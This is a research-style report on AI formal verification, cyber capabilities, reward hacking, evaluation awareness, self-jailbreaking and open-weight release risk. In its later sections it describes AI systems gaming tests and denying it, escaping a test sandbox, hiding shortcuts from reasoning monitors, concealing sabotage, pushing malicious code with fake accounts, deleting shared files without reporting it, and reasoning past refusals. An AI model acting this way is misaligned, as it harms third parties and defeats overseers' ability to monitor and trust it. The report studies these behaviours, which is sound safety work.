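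They would extend the same rule to machines. A DNA synthesis machine would not operate without a proof of safety, and AI chips would run only software that carried a proof. They expect these programs to be ordinary code, because the inner workings of neural networks look too messy to verify. Networks would discover useful methods, and AI would then rewrite those methods as code. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, compares this to a scientist who works out a new way to fly a rocket. Engineers could check and use the written method instead of putting the scientist on board to steer. He conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to write down a larger share of what they have learned.

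Tegmark and Omohundro call provably safe systems the only path to controllable AGI. They argue that a computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of its safety exists, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a powerful AI may find it. This is correct for proofs that exist in principle, since a complete list of the computer's states would count as one. But that list could be too long for anyone to write, so a safe program might have no proof that people could find.

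Critics also object that nobody can get strong guarantees about how an AI will behave in the physical world. Omohundro replies that verification already works for software, operating systems and chips, though he agrees that AI models and social systems are harder to verify. Defenders can use proofs on ordinary software whether or not anyone gets such guarantees for AI.

### What AI can verify now

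*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could write a program from a formal specification and prove it correct. The tests used Lean, Dafny and Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. Lean usually needs much of the proof spelled out, whereas Dafny and Verus use automatic solvers to fill in many steps.

| System | Solved by at least one of nine models | Solved by the best single model |
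|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% |
| Verus (Rust) | 44% | 30.9% |
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% |

Someone with access to only one model would have done noticeably worse than the higher figures people usually quote. The tasks were also small, typically needing fewer than 100 lines of code.

These scores are now out of date. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, tested newer models on 423 of the Lean tasks. Without extended reasoning or tools, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of them, hardly more than GPT-5's 22.5% in the original study. Yao then let it use extended reasoning, search Lean's mathematical library and build on its earlier attempts. It solved 60.3% with ten calls to the model per task, for about 15 cents a task, and 95.0% with 50 calls.

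Whole programs are harder because a change in one part can invalidate proofs elsewhere. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) built Lean versions of 43 real software projects, with 2,705 specifications in total, or about 63 per project. The best agent, running GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects in the 90 minutes allowed. If failures had been independent, the agent would have had only a 0.02% chance of completing a project of average size, so the failures must have clustered in a few difficult projects. Ye and colleagues found that these projects needed shared facts about the whole program that the agents never discovered.

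In 80 of the 82 complete solutions, the agent wrote a helper theorem and used it for at least two specifications. Agents also made their work easier by replacing complicated algorithms with simpler ones that met the same specifications. The simpler programs were correct but less efficient, which could matter to a company that chose the complicated algorithm for its speed.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported in autumn 2026 that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries already in use, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. Developers already tested these libraries by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs and watching for crashes. According to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи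 AI* (2026), the team automatically turned the existing fuzzing tests into specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make the program fail.

The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of testing could cover them. Here a defender, rather than an attacker, uses the prover to rule out whole groups of inputs. The proofs total about 180 million lines. The proof for a typical compiled program of 18,000 machine instructions was about 600,000 lines long, or 33 lines per instruction. During this work, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

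EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 entry points into the libraries, on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. They show that the program will exit normally, without a crash or a memory error. A library that passes could still have other bugs, such as returning wrong answers. The proofs also don't cover the compiled code that runs on most laptops and servers, because those use other kinds of processor.

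*Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes a more ambitious guarantee for a smaller target. AI agents at Google DeepMind wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptographic protections in Signal, a private messaging app, down to the machine instructions, which removes the need to trust the compiler that produced them. A year earlier, Tegmark had said that his group was working to make Signal the first formally verified messaging app. The new proof doesn't cover the rest of the app, and it would not help if someone found a mathematical flaw in Signal's cryptography.

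### Wrong and missing specifications

If the specification for a list-sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, and a proof assistant will confirm that it does. The specification should also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

Weak specifications are common even in benchmarks that experts have prepared. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and found that roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another source. Ye and colleagues reviewed every specification by hand and still missed some errors, so they let agents submit formal proofs that a specification was impossible to meet. This exposed several mistakes, though the method can't detect a specification that can be met but requires the wrong thing.

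AI models do not yet write specifications reliably. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) had models write both the specification and the program for 100 problems in each of four languages. In one language, the checker accepted 86 programs by the model Kimi-K2.7-Code, but only 17 of those had a specification that covered all the requirements. In the model's best language, the figures were 86 and 76. The checker's approval is therefore much stronger evidence that a program meets its requirements in some settings than in others, and a user who sees only the approval can't tell how strong it is.

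Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck shifts to specifications and choosing the right assumptions. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells this kind of expertise, but the benchmark results also support their conclusion.

### Hardware and people outside the proof

Even an excellent specification may describe the wrong program. Most software is written in languages such as Python, so someone has to translate it into a form that a proof assistant can handle, and the proof then applies only to the translation. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* (also titled *Formal Methods are not Slopless*) describes a similar failure in a test of an early version of Gemini. Asked to test a sorting program that contained a deliberate mistake, Gemini rewrote the program correctly, tested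 its own version and reported that it had passed.

One reader replied that developers could avoid the problem by writing software directly in Lean. Only the compiler could then introduce a mismatch, as in any other language. An author answered that most people who program with AI will keep using Python and TypeScript because those languages already have the tools and libraries. Another reader suggested having AI move whole libraries to Lean. That looks more practical now that Claude and DeepMind's agents have produced proofs of millions of lines, but companies would still have to agree to replace libraries they had used for years. Proofs about compiled code, like those for Signal, avoid the translation.

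Software runs on a physical machine, and people have corrupted data in memory chips through electrical effects that the usual description of the chip leaves out. To cover such effects in a proof, someone has to describe the chip in more detail, and someone has to review that description. For a program that controls a nuclear reactor, the description might have to include the reactor too.

The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* distinguishes between what people want, the specification, the program and the real world, and points out that errors can enter at each step between them. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. But the real world includes employees, and an attacker who tricks one into revealing a password has valid credentials. Tegmark and Omohundro also recall that for 15 years, the code meant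 to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000, so even a lock with a perfect proof would have opened for anyone who guessed the code.

Proof assistants can have flaws too. When *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* was written, developers of the proof assistant Agda had recorded 83 problems that let someone prove a false statement, nine of which were still open. Anyone who can prove one false statement can prove anything, including that a dangerous program is safe. In the replies, a Lean user blamed such weaknesses on lack of effort rather than any basic difficulty, and later pointed to a new Lean checking tool designed to withstand deliberate attack. The independent checks of the Riemann proof suggest that this reply has held up fairly well.

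### How AI finds flaws today

While verification improved, AI also became very good at breaking into software. Yao reports that in 2026 Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own, and that Anthropic held the model back from public release. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April and rated its cyber abilities as "High", the lower of the two thresholds in its safety framework.

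OpenAI later said its Astra model had reached the upper threshold, "critical". In the April 2025 version of the framework, a model crosses that threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but initially limit its most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers. It also warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. Around the same time, Anthropic relaxed some of its safeguards after customers complained about refusals. Defenders need to find flaws before they can fix them, so their requests can look much like attackers' requests.

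Logic bugs can produce wrong results without crashing a program. An online shop, for example, might let a customer claim the same refund twice. Fuzzing rarely catches these bugs because nothing visibly fails. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to find them and found that the simplest methods worked best. Developers often never write down the rules that logic bugs break. A prover can't prove anything without a written rule, but a general model may be able to detect the double refund using general knowledge of how shops work.

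Translating a program into formal language can also expose bugs, even if no proof is finished. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, asked Opus 5.5 to formalise one of the company's software toolkits. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus welcome this way of finding bugs but point out that it doesn't show that the toolkit is now correct.

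### Formal reasoning or coding skill

An attacker who thinks an input will break a program can check by running the program on it, so an attack requires a good guess and the skill to turn it into a working exploit, but not a proof. A defender who wants a guarantee that no input will break the program needs either a proof or enough time to try every input.

In mid-2026, models were much better at the work attackers do than at the proofs defenders need. *VeriContest* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on competitive programming problems. It wrote correct code for 97.5% of them, correct specifications for 57.2% and correct proofs for 13.8%, and managed all three for only 6.8%. A model that understands code this well can already look for flaws in it, but its weakness at proofs limits defenders who want to verify their software. Better formal reasoning by itself should therefore help defenders more.

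Galois makes a similar argument in *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This*, which cites AI's recent successes with open mathematical problems as a reason to expect verification to spread. It suggests that security could then depend on proving flaws impossible instead of racing to fix them. The company sells verification, so it has an interest in this forecast. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that AI also increases the need for verification, because people can't carefully review all the code it writes.

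But skill at pure mathematics may carry over to this work less than Galois suggests. Bursuc and colleagues thought models did worst in Lean mainly because their Lean training had concentrated on mathematical theorems rather than programs. Proofs about software have to track memory, changing data and thousands of routine cases, with few of the shortcuts mathematicians look for. Agent skill also clearly matters for proofs as well as attacks. In Yao's experiment, the same model went from 24.6% to 95.0% once it could reason, search a library and keep correcting its mistakes. Yao changed all three at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

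None of these studies measured how much training on mathematics improves a model's ability to break into computers. Such training can improve coding, so it probably helps attackers somewhat, even if they never ask for a proof. Attackers could also use verification to find bugs. Claude found hundreds while trying to prove that libraries were safe, and an attacker could run the same process on another organisation's software. But the process is expensive, and an attacker who needs only one flaw can usually find it more cheaply by having a model read the code.

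### Old software that nobody will rewrite

The advantage for defenders also depends on someone doing the work of securing systems. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* reports that attackers had already used an apparently AI-generated script against American water systems. The equipment in such systems has long had known weaknesses, but hackers used to need many hours to understand it, and AI now does much of that preparation. The letter asked AI companies to give defenders access to their best models during major incidents, but the signatories did not commit to any deadlines or spending.

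*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends starting with widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines, and only where there is a definite plan for people to adopt the verified version. Larger and older systems need measures that work sooner. For example, a water company might disconnect an old controller from the internet this month, while proving the controller's software correct would first require finding the code and working out what it was supposed to do.

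Verified libraries still help, because much old equipment contains copies of the same few libraries. But a hospital scanner with a ten-year-old copy is no safer until its manufacturer issues an update and the hospital installs it. If the manufacturer has gone out of business, the published fix may make the scanner easier to attack, since anyone can compare the old code with the new and find the flaw.

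## Whether reasoning training leads models to game tests or lose safety training

AI companies use tests to find out whether training on mathematics has also made a model dangerous. The results are useful only if the model behaves during a test much as it would elsewhere. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards could make the results less reliable, because it may teach a model to satisfy a check without doing the task and may make it better at recognizing tests. Separately, harmless training on mathematics or code may weaken a model's earlier training to refuse harmful requests. The evidence is most direct for the loss of refusals and least direct for test recognition.

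### Why automatic rewards invite shortcuts

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Training can produce this behavior unintentionally, because a false solution that passes the checks earns the same reward as a real one.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem. In 14 it tries to solve the problem properly, and in two it uses a shortcut that fools the checker 60% of the time. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, as in the method DeepSeek introduced. These are the average scores, with invented numbers:

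| Chance that a proper attempt succeeds | Group's average reward | Score of a proper attempt | Score of a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.86 | +0.04 | −0.26 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.16 | −0.06 | +0.44 |

Training discourages shortcuts on easy problems and strongly encourages them on hard ones. As a model improves, developers give it harder problems, where shortcuts increase reward the most. But a stronger model, though it may be better at finding shortcuts, also needs them less often, so stronger models don't necessarily cheat more.

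Leading models cheat on tests. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, reported cheating in all of its tests of cyber ability. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) adds that all five models cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. The same month, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian-language report, cites this as a prominent case of reward hacking.

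Efroni points out that cheating is hard to measure because researchers usually rely on people or other AI models to spot it, and both make mistakes. He instead plants a loophole in each task that automatically records any use of it. This reliably counts uses of the planted loopholes, though a model may also find others.

Several of the mathematical results of 2026 came from many agents working together, so it matters whether one agent's shortcut spreads to the others. Vaid studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), which reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When the instructions said that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated when it had been accepted, and 34% still cheated when an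 AI reviewer had rejected it.

The 33% may overstate how often agents cheat without encouragement, since the instructions came close to saying that only the tests mattered. Vaid's evidence about later tasks is more worrying. On a new problem with no shared work to copy, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of agents that had seen nothing. These agents picked up the habit from what they read, so a company can't prevent it just by correcting the rewards it uses in training.

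### What a proof assistant prevents

A proof assistant cuts the shortcut's chance of success from 60% to almost nothing. In the hardest case in the table, the shortcut would then score −0.09 instead of +0.44, so training would discourage it. Formal mathematics has this advantage over most other subjects that companies use for reinforcement learning.

Much mathematical training lacks the protection of a proof assistant. A checker that looks only at the final answer also rewards lucky guesses. A blind guess is right one time in 1,000 if the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, but one time in four on a multiple-choice question with four options. For proofs in ordinary language, a person or another model has to judge the argument. If the judge gives higher marks to confident writing, the model will learn to sound confident. OpenAI's olympiad team used methods meant for tasks that are hard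 to verify, so some of the best-known progress in mathematics came without a proof assistant.

Even in Lean, a model can take shortcuts if the specification is weak. In the sample that Bursuc and colleagues inspected, 9% of the specifications were too weak. At that rate, about 900 of 10,000 training problems could reward a program that leaves out part of what the specification's author wanted. The problem is worse if the model also writes the specification. In one of the languages where Kimi-K2.7-Code wrote both, a developer who rewarded every pass would mostly have rewarded incomplete work.

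Bugs in the proof assistant are a smaller opening, because a developer can run each accepted proof through several independent checkers.

### Google's training accident

Penalising shortcuts can teach a model to hide them. In October 2026, Google described such a case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

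The model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Written reasoning is worth protecting because it can reveal what a model's finished work hides. In an earlier AISI test, Claude Mythos Preview sometimes continued sabotage that it had already started. In 65% of these cases, it discussed the sabotage in its reasoning but presented its work as harmless. For two earlier Claude models, the figure was 5–8%. A monitor that saw only the finished work could easily have missed the sabotage. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* warned that several properties that make it possible to monitor written reasoning are weakening.

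### Whether cheating spreads to other misconduct

Cheating on programming tasks would be much more dangerous if learning to do it also made a model behave badly elsewhere. Anthropic researchers tested this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks that the company had used in real training. The model learned to cheat, but it also became willing to cooperate with malicious people and tried to sabotage safety research. Ordinary safety training then made it behave well in conversation, but some of the misconduct remained when it worked as an agent.

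When the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but the misconduct did not spread in this way. This suggests that the damage comes from learning to cheat against people's wishes. Changing the instructions is therefore an easy precaution for developers. InternetUA reports that Anthropic again found cheating spreading to more serious misconduct in August 2026.

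The 2025 study shows what can happen but doesn't show how often, because the researchers made sure the model knew how to cheat and chose tasks where it could. They also used programming tasks. A model that learned to exploit weak specifications in Lean might change in the same way, but it would have fewer chances to learn this because most false proofs would fail.

### Strong models that rarely cheat

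If reasoning training always made models cheat more, the best reasoning models should be among the worst offenders. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which a security company launched in December 2026, suggests otherwise. It gives the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. These are some of its results, including three that InternetUA reports:

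| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan counts other behavior besides fooling a grader as cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

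Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios to average 62.8%, so a few odd scenarios can't explain its score. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% average could come from a single scenario in which it cheated in a fifth of its runs. A user whose work resembled that scenario would see it cheat far more often than 0.8% of the time.

These results show that a model can reason well and rarely cheat, but not that reasoning training reduces cheating, because the companies also differ in their training data, their graders and how much effort they put into removing bad habits. Those choices can evidently outweigh whatever pressure towards shortcuts the training creates. To measure that pressure, researchers would have to test one model on the same scenarios before and after its reasoning training.

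A low score can also mean that the model realised it was taking a test.

### Models that recognise a test

AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models can often detect when someone is testing them. Inconsistent data or unrealistic responses from simulated tools can reveal a test. Training on mathematics could plausibly make models better at detecting tests, since looking for contradictions is a large part of mathematical work.

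The most detailed public study of the problem is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which examines an incident in July 2026. AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. The study reports that the model took actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real developer's project and used fake accounts to press for its approval. Nobody approved the code, and AISI found no real harm.

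In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. The later Claude models did so in at most 1% of runs. Anthropic appeared to have almost solved the problem within months.

But the later Claude models also suspected much more often that the scenario was a test of their alignment, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. AISI therefore could not confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

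A short calculation shows how much depends on recognition. Suppose a model never attacks when it recognises a test, and otherwise attacks at some underlying rate:

observed rate = (1 − share of tests recognised) × underlying rate

Test recognition can explain the whole fall in attacks from Mythos 5 to Claude Opus 5 only if Opus 5 recognised nearly all of its tests. If Mythos 5 recognised 2% of its tests, its underlying attack rate was about 61%. Opus 5 attacked in 1% of runs, so if its underlying rate was also 61%, it must have recognised the test about 98% of the time. If it recognised only half of its tests, its underlying rate was about 2%, which would be a large and real improvement.

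It is hard to tell which is true, because a model may notice a test without writing that it has. Asking it afterwards is also unreliable. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the purpose of the task, 45% of its answers identified a test of alignment. But the model attacked in 60% of its runs, so it cannot have recognized the test in 45% of them and held back each time. Either the question prompted the idea or the model sometimes attacked despite suspecting a test.

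Recognising a simulation can also make a test overstate the danger, because a model that believes nothing is real may attack more freely than it would in the real world. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, which makes its 32% hard to interpret. It still broke its instructions, since the targets were out of bounds even within the simulation.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take bad behavior seriously even when a model says that its surroundings are simulated. Mythos 5 had said this about a real developer. It concluded that the developer was an AI partly because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files.

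To test how far evidence could change the model's behavior, the researchers replayed the incident in a simulation. They edited the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 relied on, adding up to 16 indications that the developer was real and had nothing to do with the test. After about four, the model usually agreed, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every run they observed, even with all 16. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued the attack in three of 25 runs.

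All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers identified supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated, which let the model carry on. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that it comes partly from training that rewards finishing tasks, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to confirm this. If they are right, strong reasoning ability doesn't guarantee sound conclusions about what is allowed. Mythos 5 argued in one simulated run that a website had to be real because its security certificate was genuine, but in another it listed the certificate among the things somebody had faked.

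A score of zero can also mislead even when the model doesn't recognise the test. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in these scenarios, but its reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles rather than harm or the limits of the task. A more capable model with the same priorities might get past those obstacles. This may partly explain why the rate of attempts rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra.

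That rise is compatible with Gray Swan's 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra because Gray Swan tested a later version on ordinary tasks, while AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes cyber challenges with the model's protective filters off. A model can be honest in everyday work and still take unsanctioned actions when its task is to break into something.

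AISI compared models that differ in many ways, so its results can't show whether reasoning training in particular makes models better at recognising tests. They do show that developers need evidence beyond test results. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, where tasks are less likely to seem artificial.

### More compliance after harmless training

Loss of refusals is easier to study because researchers can send the same harmful requests to a model before and after reasoning training. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, did this with nine open-weight reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The models had been trained on mathematics, science or code, with no intention of making them less safe. On 313 clearly harmful requests, the original models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, while the reasoning models did so 60–95% of the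 time.

The grading was strict. Another model scored each answer from 1 to 5, and any score above 1 counted as harmful, even if a mostly unhelpful answer had just one useful detail. Yong and Bach also limited the models' reasoning to 500 tokens, which may have stopped some from reconsidering. Neither the strict grading nor the token limit seems likely to explain a gap this large, and Ren and colleagues also found that resistance to harmful requests weakened after training on mathematics.

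When Yong and Bach asked the reasoning models to classify the same requests, the models still correctly labelled 95–99% as unsafe. In many of the harmful answers, the model generated text acknowledging the danger, followed by a justification for helping, such as an assumption that the user had a good reason for asking. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. It occurred in 20–60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, so the rest must have other causes.

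To see what these excuses did inside a model, they looked at its activations, the numbers it calculates as it processes text. They compared the activations when the model complied with requests and when it refused, which gave them a direction that stands for compliance. They found a direction for perceived harmfulness in a similar way. For a sentence with activations *h* and a direction *v*, the score in each layer of the network is

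score = (*h* · *v*) / ‖*V*‖

where *V* combines the directions from all layers, so that the scores are comparable. A higher score means that the activations point further in that direction.

Yong and Bach then paused the model at 102 sentences that contained an excuse and had it write a different sentence each time. The original sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9. The replacements changed both by 0.2 or less. Since everything before the sentence was the same, the excuse must have caused the shift. When the researchers pushed the activations back towards perceived harmfulness, the model refused more often.

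This helps explain an earlier result, which Yong and Bach cite, that reasoning models became much safer when researchers made them answer without thinking first, since the models then couldn't reason their way out of refusing. That behavior also resembles what Mythos 5 did when it concluded that a real developer was simulated, although nobody has shown that the two have the same cause.

Yong and Bach reduced the problem by adding just 50 examples of careful reasoning about safety to one model's original 1,000 science and mathematics examples and retraining it. Harmful answers fell from 80.2% to 4.9% of the 313 requests, and the model's reasoning scores did not suffer. The model still made excuses in about 37% of its safe answers, but it no longer acted on them. The protection was weaker against deliberate attempts to get round it. On a large collection of such attempts, harmful answers fell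 from 90.7% to 19.7%.

It is less clear how much of this applies to the leading companies, which mostly rely on reinforcement learning for mathematics. Two of the nine models used only reinforcement learning in their latest training, and the comparison is weaker for both. Nvidia's model had already learned to reason by imitation, but Yong and Bach compared it with an older version that had not. The other model, Huan and colleagues' reinforcement-trained one, started as a base model. If Yong and Bach compared it with the ordinary Qwen3, part of the gap comes from Qwen3's safety training, which this model never received.

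Some evidence also suggests that reinforcement learning matters less for safety than other stages of training. A team at Google DeepMind found that most of Gemini's safety properties came from its initial training on text and from supervised fine-tuning. The team had expected otherwise and warned that the result might not hold for other companies' models or future versions of Gemini.

Large companies also add their own safety training, so the loss in the models they release should be much smaller than the one Yong and Bach measured. Anyone who trains an open-weight model further on mathematics has to add the safety examples too. Yong and Bach urge open-source developers to do this because many currently train only for better reasoning.

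## How differential progress applies to open releases of reasoning models

An open-weight model's developer has published its parameters, or weights, so anyone can download, run and retrain it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets customers use the model over the internet, so it can watch for misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards and withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer who publishes the weights permanently loses these controls. Copies can run on private machines that nobody monitors, and their owners can remove the safeguards.

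Openness also has benefits. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone, and no supplier can later change or retire it. Safety researchers need the weights for some experiments. Yong and Bach, for example, could trace how excuses weakened a model's refusals only because they could read the numbers inside it.

An open release gives attackers, defenders and researchers the same model on the same day, but some can use it sooner than others. An attacker can start that evening, while a hospital may have to wait a year for its software supplier to act.

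### A prover, a general model and a training set

Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) describes a specialised prover that the French company released in July under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people modify the model and use it commercially. The model has 119 billion parameters but is cheap to run because it uses only about 6.5 billion of them for each token. It solved 587 of 672 Putnam competition problems written in Lean, for about $4 each. The rival Seed-Prover 1.5 solved seven fewer at an estimated cost of $300 or more per problem.

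Leanstral's results depend heavily on how many tokens it is allowed to use. In Mistral AI's tests, it solved 44 problems with 50,000 tokens per attempt and 587 with 4 million. Testing an open prover with a low token limit could therefore miss most of what it can do.

Mistral AI also used Leanstral to look for bugs in code from 57 software projects. After another program translated the code into Lean, Leanstral proposed properties the code was probably meant to have and tried to prove them. This produced 47 warnings, 11 of which pointed to real bugs, including five that nobody had reported. An attacker could run the same search. Mistral AI reported no tests of misuse in its announcement.

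Leanstral is a specialist, but its knowledge extends beyond mathematics, so the argument that a prover is safe because it has no knowledge of the world does not apply to it. According to its model card, Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5 119B A6B*, it belongs to a family of general models and accepts images as well as text. It can also edit files and run commands.

GLM-5.3, a general model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), has 320 billion parameters and a permissive MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5. Z.ai trained it specifically on cyber tasks, so better reasoning alone does not explain its hacking skill.

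Several outside groups tested GLM-5.3 for risk. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security firm Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past its safeguards 64–100% of the time. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, but Irregular's results also suggest that GLM-5.3 is unusually capable for an open model.

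A training set or recipe can't do anything by itself, but it can improve many models. When Mistral AI released Leanstral, it outlined how it had trained the model and published FLTEval, a test based on real changes to the Lean project on Fermat's Last Theorem. A test is less useful than training data, but developers can still use it to choose between versions of a model, as critics feared OpenAI might do with FrontierMath.

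Training data can have a much larger effect, as Ren and colleagues showed when they improved a model's programming with mathematics problems. One of the models that lost most of its refusals in Yong and Bach's study had learned from only 1,000 examples. A file that small is easy to copy. Its risk is hard to test because the effect depends on which model someone trains with it. A publisher could train two or three popular open models on the data and check whether they still refuse harmful requests.

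### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose judging an open release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with existing technology:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

Suppose a criminal has a 10% chance of breaking into a company with the tools already available and an 11% chance with a new open model. The model's marginal risk is one percentage point, even if the criminal uses it in every successful attack.

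*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of the method. An evaluator specifies the threat, works out the risk without the release, examines existing defences, estimates how much risk the release adds, assesses how hard it would be to defend against that added risk, and states what remains uncertain.

A criminal might use Leanstral to find bugs in public code. Without it, the criminal could use a general open model or another open prover. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) cites several such provers, including Goedel-Code-Prover and Numina-Lean-Agent. Existing defences include fuzzing, although Mistral AI says such tests would typically miss one of the bugs Leanstral found. Leanstral probably adds little to what the criminal could already do, because about three-quarters of its warnings were false alarms and a general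 model can look for bugs without proving anything. Defenders can also run the same search first. The main uncertainty is how much a larger budget would improve the search.

Few developers do this kind of analysis properly. Kapoor and colleagues concluded in 2024 that existing research was insufficient to measure the marginal risk of open models in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what is already available.

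### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI made the most thorough public attempt to measure marginal risk before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open reasoning models, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained the larger model as a hostile expert with a computing budget of millions of dollars might. They compared the retrained model with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with other open models.

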